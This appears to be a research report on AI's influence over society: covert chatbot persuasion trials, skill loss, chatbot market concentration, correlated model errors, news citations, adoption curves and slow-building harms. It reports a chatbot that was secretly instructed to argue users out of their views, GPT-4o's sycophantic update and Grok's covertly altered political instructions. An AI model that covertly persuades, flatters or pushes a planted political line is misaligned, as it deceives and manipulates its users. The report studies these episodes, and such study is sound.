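Hackenburg's participants were paid to have political conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to find out what a persuasive chatbot could do in ordinary use. They built one with web search, voice and image features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

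After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

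On a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments raised support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation raised it by 21 points. The 1-point rise could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a small effect of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation.

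One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, and it appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

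The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Among people the covert arguments did reach, the estimated effect was about twice as large, but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing mention is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones.

The timing also favored the open conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately after it but weeks after many of the covert mentions. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, the gap would narrow, but most of it would remain.

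Some people sensed that something was wrong, as the covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

### Would people have these conversations anyway?

The main objection to the persuasion experiments is that few people would choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do bring up politics are also likely to be those most interested in it, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

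Still, small shares add up for habitual users. In the same analysis, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Someone who has ten conversations a week, the number Velez and colleagues paid people to have, would have about 30 such conversations a year if her interests were average. Few canvassers speak to the same voter that often, though many of the chatbot conversations would be brief, and a chatbot that simply answered the question might not push her in any direction.

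It is not known whether the effect grows with repeated conversations. In weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of the covert arguments built up. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for these arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. However, the arguments were only passing mentions, and neither study gave the same people a series of full conversations about one issue. If each conversation's effect fades over months, someone who discussed an issue with a chatbot every week might keep most of the shift seen immediately after a conversation, while someone who did so once a year would mostly return to her old view.

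Velez and colleagues may have overstated or understated what a company could achieve. They paid people to use the chatbot, told them they might encounter persuasive information, and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or steer it toward biased sources. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close race if the chatbot reached enough voters.

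### What people remember without AI

Relying on AI answers can also affect what people know later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The test was a surprise, so the result probably reflects what people remembered rather than last-minute revision. With so few people, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

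Other trials suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with mathematics or reading, people did worse and gave up sooner when they had to work alone. The losses were mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But people chose what to ask for, and those who asked for solutions may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

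*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder effect in a university course on mathematical proofs. Students who received AI help early earned higher homework scores while they had it. On a midterm exam without AI, their scores did not differ detectably from those of students who hadn't yet received it. Judged by the exam, the homework scores overstated how prepared the students were.

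People may also be misled about how much AI helps them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes that in surveys, about half of students say chatbots improve their learning. It compares this with a 2025 experiment on experienced programmers, who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer occur, but the programmers misjudged the effect on work they knew well.

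## Measuring how few systems people depend on

People can use AI heavily without a few systems gaining most of the influence. A country's users could spread their questions over dozens of unrelated systems, or they could all rely on one, and its errors would reach all of them at once.

Chatbot use is concentrated when measured by which brands people use, and much more concentrated when measured by how often they use them. Chatbots from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

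### The concentration index

Competition regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with many small sellers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score.

In their February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked US adults which chatbots they ever use. The percentages add up to 116% because many people use more than one, so they are first scaled to total 100% for the table.

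| Chatbot | Adults who use it | Scaled share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 37.9% | 1,439 |
| Gemini | 24% | 20.7% | 428 |
| Copilot | 17% | 14.7% | 215 |
| Meta AI | 14% | 12.1% | 146 |
| Grok | 8% | 6.9% | 48 |
| Claude | 6% | 5.2% | 27 |
| Character.ai | 3% | 2.6% | 7 |
| Total | 116% | 100% | 2,310 |

An index of 2,310 is equivalent to about 4.3 equal-sized services. It is above 2,000, the threshold for a highly concentrated market used in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (Nielsen, 2026).

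The index does not measure how many people use chatbots. Calculated from the figures by age in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), it is nearly the same for adults under 30 (about 2,440) and those 65 and older (about 2,290). But 61% of the younger group use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of the older group, so an error in ChatGPT could reach about three times as large a share of young adults.

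Scaling the shares also hides people who use several chatbots. The average chatbot user in the survey used about 2.4 of the seven brands, and roughly nine in ten used ChatGPT. Using several brands protects people only if they compare the answers, which few seem to do. Pew's data can't show which brands people combine, because Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT but only half the sample about each of the others.

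Some brands also share a model. Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Counting it together with ChatGPT would raise the index to about 3,420, equivalent to 2.9 services. Google would probably reach the most people of any company if AI search summaries, which 60% of adults read, were included.

### Counting visits and sessions

Pew's figures count someone who opened Gemini once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. Data on time spent are scarce, but counts of visits and sessions at least give more weight to frequent users.

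Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Gemini's rose from under 9% to between 27% and 28%, and Claude's from about 2% to nearly 9%. The marketing firm Graphite, which counted both website and app sessions at six chatbots, found much greater concentration. ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

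The published shares do not cover every small service, so the last three indexes in this table are approximate.

| What was counted | ChatGPT's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands US adults ever use, February 2026 | 38% | 2,310 | 4.3 |
| Website visits worldwide, June 2025 | 76% | About 5,900 | 1.7 |
| Website visits worldwide, May 2026 | 53% | About 3,650 | 2.7 |
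| Website and app sessions at six chatbots, September 2026 | 81% | 6,600 to 6,900 | 1.5 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows is probably due to apps. AI websites averaged 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May 2026. If a visit roughly equals a session, websites account for only about an eighth of chatbot use, so ChatGPT could lose a large share of web visits and still dominate overall. The session figures are therefore the better guide to how much people depend on one chatbot.

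The session figures still leave out search summaries. Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the study behind the figures no longer compares chatbots with search engines because it can't do so reliably.

### Whether different chatbots make the same mistakes

Counting AI companies is informative only if their products make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

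Random choice is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. When two people taking the same exam both get a question wrong, they would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

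If the errors of *n* sources have an average correlation of *r*, the sources together are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no particular misconception.

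Copies of one model are poor substitutes for independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters and did no better together than one copy alone.

The models' shared errors have not visibly spread to Metaculus's human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared human predictions on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The predictions moved toward what the models would later predict, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study could easily have missed a small effect. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

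### Whether answers are becoming more alike

If different AI models give similar answers to questions with no single right answer, people could encounter a narrower range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such prompts to more than 70 models and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%.

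Much of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even answers expressing different ideas typically scored 70% to 72% for similarity. The shared prompt didn't explain all of it, because the original pairs scored above 80% two to three times as often as these did. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5% of answers. Neither study collected human answers, so we can't tell from them whether people would have been more original.

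Studies of the trend disagree, largely because they measure different things.

- Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Models from different companies grew more alike in meaning, clearly when listing unusual uses for everyday objects but only slightly on a broader set of prompts.
- Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures, including wording, layout and the information in each sentence. Between 2024 and 2026, 21 of these changed significantly, and models grew less alike on 14 of them.
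- Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, extracted 70 million factual claims from 27 models' answers on 155 topics. The range of claims had grown over three years, but every model offered a narrower range than the top 40 Google results.

The last study is the most relevant to information, because two chatbots can word the same claim differently. But its comparison with search is demanding, since hardly anyone reads 40 search results. The models also did better when they could draw on web pages, as many chatbots now do.

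### Which outlets chatbots cite

Chatbots can also concentrate influence by sending readers to the same few publishers. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, applied the concentration index to news outlets in 76 countries. In the typical country, all five AI systems' citations were more concentrated than the outlets' web traffic, ranging from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. The systems also cited the same outlets more than the outlets' popularity would explain.

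Carragher estimates that concentration of news ownership would rise by 33% if all US search traffic followed the citations in Google's AI summaries. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery raised it by about 10%. The scenario is extreme, because people seldom click citations. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few sources.

The language of a question also affects which sources AI systems cite. When people asked in their country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of this. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

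AI systems can differ sharply in how often they use particular outlets. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that on average one news brand received 34% of each tool's journalistic citations. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the BBC in none. Google's AI summaries used the BBC in 52.5% of answers.

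Business decisions explain part of this pattern. IPPR's *Revealed* notes that the Guardian has licensed its work to AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block them. ChatGPT users in Britain may therefore see little from the BBC, the country's most widely used news source, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reporting.

Citations are spread more widely when questions cover all subjects. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the 25 most-cited sites received between 16% of citations (Copilot) and 32% (Perplexity), and that each system cited most sites only once or twice. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT showed citations for only about 6.8% of US prompts in May 2026, so the sources people can see are a poor guide to what shapes most of its answers.

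### AI's favorite words in human language

Researchers can roughly trace chatbots' influence outside the chat by tracking words that chatbots overuse. Kobak and colleagues (Science Advances, 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words such as "delves" became far more common after ChatGPT's release. From the size of the increase, they estimated that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024.

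Those authors may have just pasted in AI text, so speech is better evidence that people have absorbed its vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues, at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous," became more common in academic talks on YouTube and in podcasts after its release. Some speakers were probably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped write, though this is less likely in casual podcast conversation.

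The findings suggest that a habit of a few models can reach people who never use them, through colleagues and podcast hosts who do, although picking up a word is not the same as picking up a belief.

### Two changes that reached many people at once

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter people and endorse poor ideas. ChatGPT had between 400 million and 700 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said the following week that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had probably weakened the existing check on flattery.

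The results of OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Users soon posted examples of the flattery online. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28 and finished about a day later, so the episode lasted roughly four days.

Grok had a shorter and stranger failure on May 14, 2025, when it began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed within hours, and the replies stopped the same day. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its answers around the clock.

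People noticed both changes because the answers were so odd. A slight slant that appeared only in answers to relevant questions would be much harder to spot. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them sent about as many messages as everyone else.

Neither company reported how many answers were affected. A more ordinary change shows how quickly one decision can redirect people. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's footnote-style citations of brands with clickable brand names. Within three weeks, the share of ChatGPT's outgoing US desktop traffic that landed on a website's homepage rose from about 25% to nearly 60%, according to the marketing agency Salience. People checking a claim usually get less help from a homepage than from a specific page.

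### How far competition limits this power

People who dislike a chatbot's answers can switch to another, often for free, and many have tried several. Rivals can also grow quickly. In one year, Gemini's share of the chatbot app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to data from the research firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would therefore risk losing users. Public complaints also helped end both incidents within days. Carragher found that consulting several AI systems exposes a reader to meaningfully more news outlets than consulting one.

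Being able to switch systems protects people most against one company's deliberate slant or careless update. It protects them less against errors that come from similar training, because a second system may give the same wrong answer and the person may take the agreement as confirmation. If the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes, people who choose carefully could end up with less variety than people who choose at random.

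Many people use the AI built into products they already have instead of choosing a chatbot. Similarweb attributes Gemini's growth to its place in Google's search engine, Android phones and office software, and notes that Meta AI comes free inside apps that billions of people already use. Google's AI summaries appear automatically and have kept spreading, while use of AI Mode, which people have to select, has leveled off. Apple plans to build AI features on Gemini models, according to PPC Land, so an iPhone owner who asks Apple's assistant and then checks with Gemini might be consulting the same model twice.

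## What adoption curves say about when risks arrive

The share of people who get news from AI chatbots every week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Half the population could be getting news this way by late 2031 if everyone is a potential user, but the share will never reach half if only 30% are. The figures so far fit both assumptions equally well.

Even a reliable adoption curve wouldn't be enough to predict when harm will occur, because risks depend on adoption in different ways. Some grow with the number of users, some need only a few influential users, and some could keep growing for decades after most people have started using AI.

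### Two models of adoption

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. An adoption curve with this S-shape is called logistic if it follows the equation

dF/dt = kF(1 − F/C)

F is the share of people using the product, dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, k sets the speed, and C is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to attract others, fastest when F is half of C, and slow again near the ceiling because few potential users are left.

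Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a more flexible model in 1969. It separates two reasons for starting:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

In this equation, F is the share of eventual users who have started, and 1 − F is the share who haven't. The number p is the rate at which people start for reasons unrelated to other users, such as an advertisement or a new button on their phone. The number q measures how strongly existing users draw in others. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve.

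A change in p can greatly change how long adoption takes. If p is 0.01 a year and q is 0.4, half of the eventual users will have started after about nine years. If a company puts the product in front of everyone and p rises to 0.3, reaching half takes less than two years.

In both models, the ceiling on adoption is fixed and nobody quits. These assumptions fit refrigerators better than chatbots, because people can stop using a chatbot at any time and companies change their chatbots every few months.

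### From 7% to 10%

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year. In the Reuters Institute's figures for weekly use of chatbots for news, the odds were 7 to 93 in 2025 and 10 to 90 in 2026, a 1.48-fold increase. For half the population to use chatbots for news each week, the odds must rise ninefold from their 2026 level, to 1. At the same growth rate, that would take about 5.6 years, until around late 2031.

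If weekly use of AI for news has a ceiling of 30% of the population, the ratio of users to potential users who haven't started rose from 7:23 to 10:20, or 1.64-fold. At that rate, weekly use would pass 15% around mid-2027. Growth would then slow, and use would never reach half the population.

| Assumption | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 35% | 53% |
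| Logistic, ceiling of 30% | 10% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 27% |
| Straight line, 3 points a year | 10% | 13% | 16% | 22% | 28% |

The three projections differ by 26 points for 2032 but only by about one point for 2027, so next year's survey will probably not show which is right.

Rounding alone makes the 2031 date very uncertain. The published rise from 7% to 10% could have been from 6.5% to 10.5% or from 7.5% to 9.5% before rounding. With a ceiling of 100%, the halfway point is about four years away in the first case and almost nine years away in the second.

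Another Reuters Institute survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), found that use of AI to get news doubled from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 in the six countries it covered. With these figures, the same calculation gives a different date for the halfway point, 2029.

The worldwide average also combines regions that are at different stages of adoption and may have different ceilings. The sum of several S-curves that start at different times usually isn't an S-curve.

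The two figures are good evidence that weekly use of AI for news grew, and if nothing interrupts that growth, the 2027 figure is likely to be in the low to mid-teens. They don't show where use will level off, so they can't support a date for anything much later.

### Where growth might stop

A third yearly figure would in principle be enough to calculate the ceiling, and one exists for a broader activity, using generative AI to get information. Weekly use more than doubled to 24% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute, so the 2024 figure was below 12%. It reached 38% in 2026, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). If the 2024 figure was 11%, the logistic curve through all three points levels off at about 52%.

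That ceiling is sensitive to small changes in the 2025 figure. It would be 60% if the figure had been 23%, and 47% if it had been 25%. Three data points are also just enough to set the curve's ceiling, speed and starting level, so none are left to test whether growth is logistic. Some of the rise may come from a change in the survey, which covered six countries in 2025 and nine in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

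Non-users' plans offer another estimate of the ceiling on adoption. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots, and 21% of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. Together, these groups made up about 60% of adults. If 60% is the ceiling and growth since August 2024 follows a logistic curve, about 55% of adults would use chatbots in February 2027. With a ceiling of 100%, about 60% would. Pew's margin of error is under 2 points, so repeating the survey then might show which projection is closer, but Pew has changed its question since 2024, which makes both projections less certain.

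Sixty percent is at best a near-term ceiling. In Norway, 69% of people used generative AI in 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 49% used a chatbot at all in February. The gap more likely reflects differences in the samples and in the products people had in mind than three months of growth.

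The share of adults who use chatbots for news should level off below the share who use chatbots at all. In February, 13% of US adults used chatbots for news, or a little over a quarter of chatbot users. If that proportion stayed the same and 60% of adults used chatbots, about 16% would use them for news. The proportion could rise, but the Digital News Report finds that use of AI for news is growing more slowly than use of AI in general, as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

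People can also come to depend on AI much faster than the number of users grows. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, in which the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The 8% looks low beside the 24% who told Pew in February that they used chatbots daily, so part of the jump may come from how the poll measured frequency. Even so, a curve of weekly use would not show people moving from weekly to daily use.

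### Reach times effect

A chatbot's effect on an election depends on the share of voters it reaches and how far it moves them. In the British survey described earlier, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 election. In the eight-week American experiment, covert arguments moved support for a policy by about 1 point, and a single open conversation moved it by 21. If 13% of voters moved by an average of 1 point, support in the whole electorate would move by 0.13 points, compared with 2.7 points if they moved by 21.

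The table shows the same calculation for the 8% of US adults who used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections and for the 60% who might soon use chatbots for any purpose.

| Share of voters reached | Overall shift if each moves 1 point | Overall shift if each moves 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.08 points | 1.7 points |
| 13% | 0.13 points | 2.7 points |
| 60% | 0.6 points | 12.6 points |

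Raising the share of voters who use chatbots from 13% to 60% makes the estimated political influence less than five times as large, while replacing a passing mention with a full persuasive conversation makes it 21 times as large. So a forecast of political influence depends more on what chatbots say to people than on how many people use them.

The 2.7 points is an upper bound for a reach of 13%, because it rests on several generous assumptions:

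- Everyone in the 13% has a full conversation about the issue, when many probably looked up a fact or two.
- Every conversation pushes in the same direction.
- People vote immediately afterward. In a related test on the same platform, about 40% of the effect was gone after three weeks.
- Voters are as easy to move on a prominent election as on basic income, about which few Americans have firm views.
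- Everyone who changes a stated opinion also changes their vote.
- No campaign, friend or news report argues back.

The smaller figure isn't a lower bound either, because a chatbot with no instructions to persuade may push some people one way and others the opposite way, with no net effect. Both figures are only a guide to scale, since the calculation combines a British survey with an American experiment.

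The same arithmetic gives the share of people chatbots must reach to cause a particular harm. Suppose a half-point shift in support would change the result of a referendum. If each conversation moves people by 21 points, chatbots need to reach only 2.4% of voters, a level they passed some time ago. If each person moves by 1 point, chatbots need to reach half of all voters. With weekly news use as a stand-in for reach, they would get to half in late 2031 if the ceiling is 100%, and never if it is 30%.

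### When reach is a poor guide

Multiplying reach by effect assumes that twice as many users means twice as much harm. Harm from shared errors may grow faster than that, because as more people pick up an error, fewer are left to correct it. Suppose each person has five friends, and everyone who uses a certain chatbot picks up the same false belief. If half the population uses it, about 3% of people have five friends who all share the belief. If 80% use it, that figure rises to 33%. The real figures would be higher at every level of use, since friends tend to have similar habits.

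Other risks can arise even when very few people use AI. A reporter at a news agency who copies a wrong crime figure from a chatbot can pass it to millions of readers, most of whom never asked an AI anything. An official who relies on AI while drafting vaccination advice can affect everyone who follows it. There are far too few reporters and officials for their use of AI to show up in a national survey.

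These risks depend on AI use within the profession, which may already be near its ceiling, rather than on when the public reaches 30% or 50%. AI News Dashboard, an anonymous website that summarizes industry research, reports that 82% of journalists use some form of AI, citing a 2026 survey by the public relations company Muck Rack. That figure presumably includes transcription and spell-checking, so it is weak evidence of how many journalists take facts from chatbots. Newsrooms and ministries also have editors, lawyers and colleagues who may catch a mistake before it spreads, but the risk may well exist now.

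### Harms that build up slowly

Many users already worry that AI is weakening their thinking. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users of large language models felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% at least sometimes felt lazy when using them. Among all US adults, 15% were confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 55% were not. These are impressions, and people may feel lazy even when the effort they saved wasn't worth making.

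If skills decline, the decline will lag well behind adoption. Adults who learned to compare sources before 2022 may lose the habit gradually, and the skill will become rarer still as people who never learned it replace them. A child who is 12 in 2026 will be 30 in 2044, so even if AI use stopped growing in 2030, its full effect on the workforce's skills might not appear until the 2040s.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader kind of slow harm. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each replacement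 can be sensible on its own.

On culture, the paper warns that AI will increasingly produce, select and pass on ideas as well as help people find them. Ideas that spread well among AI systems could then become common even if they are bad for people. Changes in the economy, politics and culture could also reinforce one another. For example, a company that earns more from AI has more money to influence politics, and a public that gets its information from AI may be less able to object.

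There are several good objections to this argument. People would still own companies and vote, so losing their importance as workers need not mean losing control. AI can also help people understand policies and organize, and in the British experiment ordinary chatbots taught people about politics as well as web search did. Institutions sometimes respond to a threat once it becomes visible. The argument also doesn't include a rate of change, so it can't be combined with an adoption curve to produce a date. Its defenders could answer that institutions fail to notice processes made up of small, reasonable steps, but this also makes the theory hard to test.

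*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which language models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. The paper suggests that this loop could reduce the diversity of opinion and entrench false beliefs.

An invented example shows why such a loop could matter. Suppose chatbots lean 2 points to one side of average opinion, and people move a tenth of the way toward the chatbots every year. If the chatbots stay the same, opinion moves 0.2 points in the first year, less in each later year, and never more than 2 points overall. But if companies retrain the chatbots every year on current opinion, and each new version leans 2 points beyond it, opinion keeps moving 0.2 points every year. A yearly poll with a margin of error of 3 points might not reveal this change for 15 years.

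Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis with simulations and with records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in conversations after new versions came out, as the hypothesis predicts. The drops could have other causes, because a new version can attract different users or lead the same users to try different tasks. Less diverse conversations also don't show that people's beliefs outside them became less diverse.

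The loop is weakest for claims that people can check against the world. If a model learns the wrong date for an eclipse, people will see the error when the eclipse happens, and companies can train models on measurements and official records as well as on opinions. Some evidence from earlier in this report also counts against lock-in. The range of factual claims in models' answers has grown over three years, and expert forecasters did not noticeably drift toward AI's views after ChatGPT appeared. Lock-in seems more plausible for values, tastes and historical judgments, which no event can settle.

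### Slow institutions and fast defaults

Researchers disagree about how quickly this can happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology improves. In medicine, for example, clinical trials still take years even if AI designs drugs quickly, so the next question is how to speed up testing safely. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but remained under human control.

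Data on work support them. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in late 2024. Yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a later estimate from the same research that AI assisted with only 1.6% to 6.6% of work hours, which suggests that most work went on much as before.

The argument for faster change is that AI can reach people by default. A person doesn't have to choose an AI search summary, learn to use it or even know what it is. In the Bass model, placing AI in a search engine or phone makes p very large, so adoption looks more like a step than an S-curve. By March 2026, Google had launched its summaries in 47 of the 48 markets in the Digital News Report, according to the Reuters Institute.

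Many people now encounter AI through features built into other products. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) found that 20% of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week. That is twice the share who use chatbots for news weekly in the Digital News Report, although the two surveys cover different countries. *How people use AI in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) also highlights growth in AI built into other applications.

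The search experiment suggests that defaults can deepen people's dependence on AI, beyond merely exposing them to it. When people saw an AI summary, they clicked through to other websites almost 40% less often, even though they hadn't decided to adopt anything. For everyday lookups, this evidence favors the fast view. But defaults don't always work. Google also promotes AI Mode, and its use has leveled off.

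Both views can be right about different things, and the combination is worrying. If people's habits change in months while schools, newspapers and election offices take years, the slow pace of institutions delays disruption but also prolongs the period in which people rely on AI without good safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues draw a related conclusion when they call for society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks.

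### Comparison with the internet and social media

Earlier technologies spread at a similar pace to chatbots. The table uses Pew's surveys of US adults to show how fast the odds of use grew, so that technologies that started from different levels can be compared.

| Technology | Period | Share of adults using it | Growth in the odds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1995 to 2000 | 14% to about 50% | 1.4-fold |
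| Social media | 2005 to 2011 | 5% to about 50% | 1.6-fold |
| Chatbots | August 2024 to February 2026 | 33% to 49% | 1.6-fold |

Chatbots spread unusually fast at first. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, a third of adults had used one. Most people already owned a phone or laptop on which they could use a chatbot, whereas early internet users needed a computer and a connection. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the Reuters Institute's latest survey, puts weekly use of generative AI at roughly half the population of nine high-income countries within four years of ChatGPT's launch.

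The internet and social media also show how hard it is to predict from early adoption curves alone how many people will eventually use a technology. Both passed the halfway point at a similar speed, but internet use in the United States went on to exceed 90%, while social media use leveled off at around 70%.

Adoption curves for social media would not have predicted when the harm would arrive. Half of American adults were using social media by 2011, but false news there became a major public concern only around the 2016 presidential election. In those five years, the number of users grew much less than the effort that campaigns, advertisers and foreign governments put into reaching them.

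### What experts forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is among the most systematic attempts to forecast AI's effects. Murphy and colleagues report on its first three rounds, in which up to 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists gave numerical forecasts. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions.

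The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. A quarter of experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. The median member of the public said 10%. The experts had seen an outdated starting estimate of 2% rather than the newer midpoint of 4.1%, and this may have lowered their forecasts.

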